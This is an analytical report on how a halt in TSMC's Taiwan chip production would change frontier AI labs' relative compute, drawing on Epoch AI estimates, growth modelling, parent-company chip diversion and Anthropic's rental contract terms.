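# How a halt in Taiwan's chip production would affect the ranking of AI labs by computing power

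## How frontier labs get their compute, and what a halt in Taiwan would stop

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They research, train and run these models on specialised processors, and a lab's compute is the computing power it can use for this work. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these processors, most of them in Taiwan.

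If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, the labs would keep the chips they already use, which are in data centres far from the island, but they would stop receiving most of their new ones. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could cause such a halt, and its length would depend heavily on the cause. A lab's compute position, meaning its compute relative to its rivals', might then stay as it was on the day of the halt, or it might keep shifting as labs competed for existing chips. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how the chips are made and how many each lab has.

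### From a design to a running chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs the Blackwell chips that made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. It sends the designs to TSMC, whose plants etch the circuits onto silicon wafers. Most of TSMC's facilities are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. AI chips need leading-edge wafers, which here means those made with processes of 5 nanometres and below, and TSMC holds the vast majority of the world's capacity for them.

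The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks, to feed it data fast enough. HBM is now the most expensive part of the chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the stacks and ship them to TSMC, which does not make HBM itself.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), this step is so hard to replace because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity too, so even memory from South Korea has to pass through TSMC before anyone can use it.

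Next, manufacturers build the finished chips into servers. Taiwanese firms do much of this work, in Taiwan and Mexico. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) reports that Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan. Mexico also imports servers from Taiwan, worth $28.4 billion according to S&P Global (2026). Moving assembly closer to American customers has therefore not removed Taiwan from the supply chain, and server plants in Mexico can do little without chips.

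The last step is installing the servers in a data centre, where they need power, cooling and networking before they can run. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks.

These steps run in series, so a halt at TSMC would idle steps that happen elsewhere. Memory makers could keep producing stacks, but they would have few processors to attach them to. A halt would also leave some chips half-made, with no obvious way to finish them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that at the end of September 2025, Nvidia had Blackwell chips whose wafers were complete but which still lacked packaging and memory.

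Unlike the shortages the industry has already had, a halt would stop production of most leading-edge wafers. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory took its place during 2025. Wafers were less of a problem because AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and the rest went to phones, computers and other products. A chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them, but in a halt there would be far fewer to buy at any price.

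### Switching designers would not avoid the risk

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Labs also have alternatives. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium chips with help from outside partners. AMD sells chips that compete directly with Nvidia's.

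All four send their designs to TSMC for manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about half of Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025 ran Trainium2 chips, and the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs. This mix gives Anthropic some protection if one designer has a bad product year or favours another customer, but almost none against a halt in Taiwan, because TSMC makes all of these chips.

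The main exception is Huawei. American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips says little when one chip does several times the work of another. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its unit the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that labs now commonly use for both training and running models:

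H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, about two-thirds as many as an H100. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic in Indiana, equivalent to about 470,000 H100e.

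H100e is based on chips' specifications rather than their measured performance. Chips also differ in memory, connection speed and software quality. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the limit. It is less accurate when a model is answering users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two labs with equal H100e could therefore have quite different capacities to serve customers, particularly if one has newer chips.

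### What each lab had at the end of 2025

The chips that a lab uses and the chips that it owns are often not the same. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside companies with enormous fleets, but they share those fleets with advertising systems, social-media feeds and, in Google's case, paying cloud customers. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind probably used less than half. (Five large data-centre owners, the hyperscalers, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at that date.)

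Compute position here means how much compute a lab uses, because that limits its research and products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers that Epoch believes had the most compute. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (median, million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Main source of chips |
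|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

The ranges around the medians for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so widely that nobody outside the companies can be sure which ranked first. Meta could also have been ahead of Anthropic. SpaceXAI's fifth place is fairly certain, since most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

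The evidence behind the figures also varies. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate based on power.

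The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's central case is 1,380 megawatts, with 52% running Trainium2 at about 754 H100e per megawatt and 48% running Nvidia chips and TPUs at about 977. The total is 1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977), or 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests a lower figure, since it was only about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, whereas the power figures imply a ratio of nearly three-quarters. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and either would narrow the gap between the two measures.

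The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on a guess about how each lab's parent company divides its chips. The parent could also change that division quickly, so a single number for either lab understates how uncertain its rank is.

### How far the picture has moved in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of individual labs' compute stop at December 2025, and most later evidence is about spending and electrical power. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times what it spent in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025.

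Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that much growth would mean about four times as many H100e as a year earlier, or roughly 7 million for OpenAI. A newsletter by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, also gives a figure of 5 GW for Anthropic in 2026. If these forecasts are about right, the two labs are now much closer to equal in computing power than the table shows, though data centres often open late.

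By August 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site held about 1.1 million H100e, nearly twice what the whole lab used at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as also using the site. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100e. Deals like these move compute between labs without new chips from Taiwan, so a halt would not by itself prevent them.

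Labs also announce figures that combine running chips with contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had reached 10 GW of American capacity years ahead of schedule, with 3 GW of it contracted in the previous 90 days. A few months earlier, at the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 GW. Most of the 10 GW was therefore future capacity, and much of it would need chips that TSMC had not yet made. Installed compute, meaning the chips already running in data centres, is the relevant measure in a halt.

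### Stock, flow and the cost of a lost year

A halt would cut the supply of new chips but leave installed ones in place. AI compute has grown so fast that the computing power added in a single year can exceed the total added in all previous years. In a slow-growing industry, losing new supply would hardly matter for a year or two.

By the end of 2025 chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total. That total had tripled during the year, so roughly 13 million were sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but the quantities are now far larger. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, more than the median estimate for any lab's entire compute nine months earlier.

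Chips wearing out would make little difference early in a halt. They generally last several years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that retirements have only a small effect on total compute, because recent shipments make up most of it. A lab's compute would therefore level off rather than fall sharply.

The world's running compute would keep growing for a time after a halt, as chips already sold were installed. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay between sale and use is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The remaining 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. Had production halted then, installing them could have increased running compute by between a quarter and two-thirds. Which labs benefited would have depended on whose orders those chips were filling.

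After that, the loss compounds. If a lab plans to quadruple its compute every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024 and 2025, a six-month halt would leave it with half the compute it had planned to have by then, and a one-year halt would leave it with a quarter, ignoring the pipeline. Labs that planned to grow faster would fall further short of their plans.

Because compute is growing fast, the date of a halt could also decide which lab is ahead. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 put Anthropic at 209,000 H100e and OpenAI at about 385,000, which gave Anthropic 54% as much compute as OpenAI. A year later it had 68%, though the size of the shift is uncertain because the two Anthropic estimates use different methods and have wide margins. Since then, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If compute followed spending exactly,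 which it does not, Anthropic would catch up in the spring of 2027. But Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* quotes a memo in which OpenAI called its build-up "materially ahead and widening", with 30 GW planned for 2030 against the 7 to 8 GW it expected Anthropic to have by the end of 2027. Those targets are three years apart, so they don't show which lab would be ahead on a given date, and both depend on TSMC continuing to deliver chips.

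## The case that the ranking would freeze

If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, the labs that depend on them would all stop growing at about the same time, and each would keep its installed compute. The lab that was ahead would therefore stay ahead, by roughly the same margin, until production recovered. Most writers on a halt compare countries rather than labs, but the reasoning for labs is short. It needs four premises:

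1. Rival labs depend on the same supplier, so a halt stops growth for all of them.
2. Surviving supply, meaning the new AI chips that manufacturers can still finish and deliver during a halt, is small compared with the installed stock.
3. Installed chips stay with the labs that use them now.
4. Chips wear out at similar rates everywhere.

The last two are contested. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic might reassign them when contracts allow. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical, so many chips would probably stay with their current renters for a while. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, have agreed to pay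 up to twice their original rate. Those customers were willing to pay more to keep their old chips, but a richer rival could outbid them. Chips might also wear out unevenly because some fleets are older than others, though this would matter mainly in a halt lasting years.

Published figures are good enough to test the claims about a shared supplier and a small surviving supply.

### One supplier, several production lines

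The first premise holds well for American labs, since TSMC makes their main chips no matter which company designs them. These chips also depend on the same supplies of packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value.

The case for a freeze is weaker if only some of TSMC's plants stop. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use a 5-nanometre process, and Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use a 3-nanometre process. If an earthquake badly damaged the 3-nanometre lines and spared the rest, a lab waiting for TPUv7s would lose more than a lab waiting for Blackwells. A blockade that stopped all exports would cut off both chips, so the case for a freeze is stronger there.

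### How new chips would change the ratio

Whether two labs' compute positions stay fixed depends on how much new compute arrives after the halt and how they divide it:

ratio after the halt = (A + aF) ÷ (B + bF)

A and B are the two labs' installed compute on the day of the halt. F is the new supply that comes into use worldwide after that day, including chips sold earlier but not yet running. The labs' shares of F are a and b.

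The ratio stays at A/B if F is zero or if a/b equals A/B, meaning each lab receives new chips in proportion to what it already has. Otherwise the ratio moves from A/B towards a/b, and moves further the larger F is compared with the labs' existing compute. If lab A starts ahead, lab B overtakes it only when (b − a)F is greater than A − B.

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and Anthropic 1.19 million, a ratio of 1.46 and a gap of about 0.55 million. If 4 million H100e came into use after a halt on that date and each lab received 10% of them, the ratio would fall to (1.74 + 0.40) ÷ (1.19 + 0.40), or 1.35, and OpenAI would still lead. To catch up, Anthropic would need a share of the new compute 14 percentage points larger than OpenAI's. That is a large difference, since OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of all the AI compute running at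 the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 8 million H100e came into use, Anthropic would need a share only 7 points larger.

The size of F depends partly on how much chip production survives. Chip companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, a pace of 16 million a year. If a tenth of that production continued outside Taiwan, it would add 1.6 million H100e in a year, or 8% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. This is small compared with the world's stock, as the argument requires. But it is more than Anthropic's entire compute at the time, so it could still change the ranking if most of it went to one lab.

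### The freeze would start months after the halt

A chip takes so long to make that many would be partly finished on the day of the halt. Epoch AI puts wafer production roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. What happens to these chips depends on what the halt stops:

- If only wafer production stops, TSMC can keep packaging the wafers it has already made, and shipments continue for about 16 weeks.
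- If packaging stops as well, only chips that have already passed through it can ship, which covers about 8 weeks.
- If nothing can leave Taiwan, shipments from the island end at once, however many finished chips are there.

At the pace of late 2025, 16 weeks of shipments would total about 4.9 million H100e, and 8 weeks about 2.5 million. Both figures assume that the later steps run normally, which is optimistic after a major earthquake and even more so in a war.

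Companies have also sold chips that nobody has yet switched on. Installing the 4 to 8 million H100e waiting at the end of 2025 would have raised the world's running compute by 25% to 67%. With 16 more weeks of shipments, the increase would have been 56% to 108%. If a halt had affected only wafers, the world's running compute might therefore have doubled before growth stopped.

The last of these chips would start running about five to ten months after the halt, if server assembly and installation take one to six months. Until then, the labs' positions could change almost as they normally do.

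The backlog may now be smaller relative to the installed stock. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that hyperscalers brought Nvidia's new Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate for compute, 2.6-fold a year, a one-month delay leaves a backlog worth about 8% of running compute, and a three-month delay about 27%.

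But one month is probably too short for the industry as a whole. That figure describes Nvidia's largest customers, and it may count only the time after they receive a system. Chip companies often record a sale earlier, when they deliver to a server maker. Delays can also lengthen suddenly. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many Nvidia GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also points out that customers may temporarily buy chips they cannot yet install, to secure future supply. Buyers who saw a blockade coming would have a strong reason to do this, so the backlog could be unusually large when a halt began.

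### Chips already abroad and chips trapped in Taiwan

A blockade could trap part of the backlog, because a chip that Nvidia has sold may still be at a server maker's plant in Taiwan. If half of the chips waiting at the end of 2025 had been in Taiwan, a blockade would have cut the boost to running compute from 25–67% to about 13–33%. The true fraction is unknown, because sales figures do not show where the chips are.

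Nvidia also holds unsold inventory, which Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) puts at $39.7 billion on 25 October 2026. (Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar.) Inventory is usually valued at cost, so it should be compared with what Nvidia's products cost to supply, not their selling price. Revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter and a gross margin of 74.8% imply costs of about $29.2 billion, so the inventory would cover about 18 weeks of sales.

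Most of this inventory is unfinished, though. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, reports that raw materials and work in process made up 78% of Nvidia's inventory one quarter earlier, compared with 42% the year before. If the October mix was the same, finished products, including some that aren't AI chips, were worth about $8.7 billion, or roughly four weeks of sales.

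The other $31 billion or so would help much less. Nvidia has been buying scarce memory well ahead of need, and memory is useless without processors. The makeup of the work in process isn't disclosed, so Epoch AI assumes that half the unfinished units are bare processors and the other half already have their memory and packaging. The bare processors would still need CoWoS packaging, so a halt that stopped packaging would strand them, probably in Taiwan.

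Nvidia's supply commitments, at $390 billion, are far larger than its inventory, but they are agreements to buy components and manufacturing capacity in the future. They would not increase the number of chips its suppliers could make during a halt, though they might help Nvidia get served first once production resumed.

The chips that did reach data centres would probably not go to labs in proportion to their installed compute. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, so a lab that rents would depend on which cloud companies had chips on the way and which customers they had promised them to. The fastest-growing labs also tend to take a larger share of new chips than they hold of old ones, as OpenAI must have done in 2025, when its compute roughly quadrupled while the world's stock tripled. Some existing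 trends would therefore continue after the halt as the backlog was installed.

### The date of the halt could decide who leads

The order of the labs changed during 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 put Google DeepMind first with 420,000 H100e, followed by OpenAI with about 385,000, Meta's AI lab with 248,000, Anthropic with 209,000 and xAI with 203,000. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had passed DeepMind, and Anthropic had passed Meta. If growth had stopped at the end of 2024, Anthropic would have stayed fourth.

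These older estimates are rough. DeepMind's 90% range for 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e, and Meta's from 124,000 to 480,000. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives OpenAI 506,000 rather than 385,000, which would have put it first in 2024. But Anthropic's compute grew more than fivefold in a year, while that of the lab ranked just above it grew fourfold. When growth rates differ that much, moving the date of a halt by a few months can affect the ranking.

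The possible crossing of OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2027 is the clearest current example. It assumes that each lab's compute grows from its end-2025 median as fast as its spending, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. After t years OpenAI would have 1.743 × 3^t million H100e and Anthropic 1.190 × 4^t million. They would be equal when

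t = ln(1.743 ÷ 1.190) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.33 years

which is the end of April 2027, when each would have about 7.5 million H100e.

| Date when growth stops | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| Mid-2026 | 3.02 | 2.38 | 1.27 |
| End of 2026 | 5.23 | 4.76 | 1.10 |
| End of April 2027 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| End of 2027 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 0.82 |

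A freeze at the end of 2026 would keep OpenAI about 10% ahead, while a freeze a year later would keep Anthropic ahead by a larger margin. This difference could come from the date alone, without any change in the labs' talent or products.

The dates in the table are when growth stops, which is later than the halt itself because the labs would still have a backlog of chips to install. Suppose the halt came at the end of 2026 and both labs kept installing chips at their previous rates for three more months. OpenAI would finish with 6.9 million H100e and Anthropic with 6.7 million, a lead of about 2% for OpenAI. If the backlog lasted six months, Anthropic would finish ahead, with 9.5 million to OpenAI's 9.1 million. The same halt could therefore freeze the ranking with either lab ahead, depending on how many chips each had on the way.

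### How much the uncertainty blurs the example

Spending is an imperfect proxy for compute, but this affects the crossing date less than it might seem to. Compute usually grows faster than spending because computing power gets cheaper. If it got cheaper at the same rate for both labs, both would grow faster than the table shows, but the crossing date would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio between their growth rates.

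The date when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI would change if the labs paid different prices for compute. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus capacity from SpaceX costs it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. That is more than twice its whole cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suggests that the price may include a large premium. Some of Anthropic's extra spending may therefore have bought less compute than the fourfold figure implies. If its compute were growing 3.5-fold a year rather than fourfold, and OpenAI's were still growing threefold, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the middle of 2028 instead of April 2027.

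Uncertainty in the starting figures is a bigger problem. If OpenAI was at the bottom of its 90% range at the end of 2025 and Anthropic was at the top of its own, Anthropic was already ahead, with 1.72 million H100e to OpenAI's 1.25 million. If OpenAI was at the top and Anthropic at the bottom, Anthropic would not catch up until the spring of 2029.

The two estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in opposite directions. If their errors are independent and roughly lognormal, and the growth rates are held fixed, the 90% range for the crossing date runs from autumn 2025 to late 2028. The early end is hard to believe, since Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025. The errors are also partly shared, because both estimates start from power figures that OpenAI supplied and use similar assumptions about the computing power of Nvidia chips per megawatt. An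 error that raised or lowered both estimates by the same proportion would not change the crossing date. The range from the starting figures should therefore be somewhat narrower, though uncertainty about the growth rates widens it again.

In the example, OpenAI would be about 12% ahead of Anthropic if the freeze came in early December 2026. With the same ranges for the starting figures, OpenAI could have anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times Anthropic's compute. A freeze would fix the ratio somewhere in that range, but outsiders could not say with any confidence which lab was ahead.

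## The case that owners of chips would gain on labs that rent them

Many of the world's AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models, and a lab could keep growing through a halt by taking some of them over. Google or Meta could reassign such chips to its own lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to find an owner with chips to rent and outbid other customers. The argument that a halt would freeze the ranking assumes that installed chips stay with the labs that use them now.

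A halt would also give owners less reason to rent to rivals. In normal times, Google can rent chips to Anthropic and order more for DeepMind. Once new chips stop arriving, every chip Anthropic rents from Google is one DeepMind cannot use. On this view, labs whose parent companies own chips would gain more on the others the longer the halt lasted.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, a little over a tenth of the total.

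That leaves about 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Here they matter mainly as companies that rent chips to labs. Oracle uses its AI chips mostly for cloud customers, and Epoch AI considers the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. These three companies would have less to gain from taking chips away from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the argument that owners would gain applies to only about half of what the hyperscalers own. It also applies to SpaceX and its lab, SpaceXAI.

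The median estimates for the five leading labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million H100e, or about half if it was 12 million. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. It suggests that much of the rest went to second-tier labs, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generators, and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

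To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI works out how many have been sold, mainly from the revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and divides them among buyers. Nvidia rarely names its customers, but it has disclosed that the largest four or five provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment and buildings. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

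There is less evidence on how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. That half includes some of DeepMind's work, because Google counts businesses that use its Gemini models as cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall (range 32% to 67%). It estimates that Meta's lab uses about 52% of Meta's running compute (range 33% to 81%), but calls this estimate rough.

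### How much Google and Meta could move

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google was running roughly 4 million H100 equivalents. DeepMind used about 1.6 million, so giving it all of Google's running compute would have multiplied its compute by 2.5. Epoch AI's September model, which allows for a longer delay between buying chips and running them, puts Google's total at 3.42 million and lowers the multiple to 2.2.

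How much DeepMind's compute could grow depends on its current share of Google's compute, which is uncertain. If DeepMind already used 67%, its compute could grow only 1.5-fold, and if it used 32%, 3.1-fold. Either way, a full diversion would give it Google's whole fleet. The low estimate for that fleet, 2.6 million H100e, is above the high estimate for OpenAI's compute, 2.2 million. If Google had given DeepMind all its compute at the end of 2025, DeepMind would almost certainly have ranked first.

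Meta had less computing power to divert to its lab. It had about 1.72 million H100e running, of which the lab used 0.89 million, and the lab probably rented about 0.09 million more from cloud companies. If Meta had given the lab all of its own chips, the lab would have had 1.8 million H100e, about 1.8 times what it had before and roughly as much as OpenAI.

Neither company would divert everything, because both earn their money from the other uses. Google's 3.42 million H100e can be split using Epoch AI's medians:

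- DeepMind's research and models used about 1.58 million.
- Other cloud customers, including Anthropic, used about 1.1 million.
- Google's remaining internal uses, such as advertising, search, translation and maps, took about 0.74 million.

Google has contracts to supply much of the computing power in its cloud customers' share. If it took nothing from those customers, it could move at most 0.74 million H100e to DeepMind, and its advertising and search systems would still need some of that. Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its recommender systems used nearly all of its other 0.83 million H100e.

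| What the parent company diverts | Lab's compute afterwards (million H100e) | Multiple of end-2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google: half of its other internal uses | 1.95 | 1.2 |
| Google: all of its other internal uses | 2.32 | 1.5 |
| Google: everything, including cloud customers' chips | 3.42 | 2.2 |
| Meta: half of its recommender systems | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Meta: all of its recommender systems | 1.82 | 1.8 |

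These gains are much smaller than 2.5-fold, but they could still change the ranking. At the end of 2025, DeepMind was only 0.16 million H100e behind OpenAI on the median estimates. Google could have closed that gap by giving DeepMind about a fifth of the compute in its other internal uses. Meta's lab was 0.19 million H100e behind Anthropic, and Meta could have closed that gap with a little under a quarter of its recommender systems' compute.

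### What diversion would cost the owners

Meta sells over $200 billion of advertising a year, and it credits its recommender systems with much of the recent growth in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Renting the equivalent of half those systems' compute, about 0.41 million H100e, would have cost roughly $4.9 billion a year at the price Epoch AI uses for 2025, or less than 2.5% of Meta's advertising revenue. If moving that many chips from the recommenders to its lab cut revenue by more than the rental cost, Meta would have done better to rent chips for the lab instead.

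A halt would probably raise the price of renting chips, which would make it more attractive for owners to divert their own chips to their labs. If rents tripled, diverting chips would be cheaper for Meta than renting them as long as it lost less than about 7% of its advertising revenue. Meta might also accept a loss for the sake of its lab, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

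A deal Google made in 2026 suggests that it does not regard its other chips as spare. It agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI estimates that a recent TPU costs Google less than $1 per H100e-hour. The world's largest owner of AI chips therefore chose to pay more than four times what the same computing power costs on its own chips, rather than cut back some of its existing services. Google may want the SpaceX chips for cloud customers who prefer Nvidia, so the deal is weaker evidence about DeepMind, but it does show that an owner of chips can also be short of compute.

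Meta also rents computing power. In 2025 it signed large cloud deals with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google, so in a halt it would have its own chips but would still depend on cloud providers to honour their contracts.

### What the contracts promise

OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a weak position if their landlords could simply take chips back. For most of Anthropic's capacity, they probably can't do so cheaply. Anthropic published the main terms in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares them contract by contract. The five largest with a stated amount are:

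| Supplier | Amount | Term | How the agreement can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
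| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a material breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or drop capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |

In an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. By November the total had reached about $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

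These terms would make it expensive for Google to move Anthropic's chips to DeepMind. Doing so would probably be a material breach, and Anthropic could then stop making its minimum payments, which average about $16 billion a year. Google might also owe damages. It could still decide that winning the AI race was worth the money, but it would give up far more than the cost of running the chips.

The published terms protect suppliers more clearly than they protect Anthropic. They set out how much Anthropic must pay even if it uses less than it planned. Mint's *Explained* describes the same arrangement with Amazon, under which Anthropic owes the difference if its spending falls short. A minimum payment does not by itself give Anthropic a right to particular chips, and the public terms do not make clear how much running capacity each supplier must keep available. Anthropic warns investors that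 suppliers could reduce, reprice or end its access to compute.

Much of the money Anthropic has committed is also for chips that do not exist yet. Broadcom is due to deliver more TPUs from 2027, AMD's first chips should arrive that year, and other TPU deliveries run from 2028 to 2031. In a halt, a long contract would help Anthropic keep the chips it already has, but Anthropic would not receive chips that could not be made. Under some contracts, it would not have to pay for the missing chips. The cloud company Nscale, for example, bills Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

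A halt could count as force majeure, the legal term for an event outside a party's control that excuses it from a contract. Tom's Hardware lists no force majeure terms in its comparison, and no rule about which customers come first when a supplier runs short. If the contracts do contain an ordinary force majeure clause, a supplier could probably use it to excuse late deliveries from TSMC. It would have a harder time using the clause to take back running chips, because a blockade of Taiwan would not stop a data centre in Indiana from operating. Priority among customers might matter more in practice, because a cloud company with a few thousand new chips and several customers waiting would have to choose between them, and no public document establishes how it would do so.

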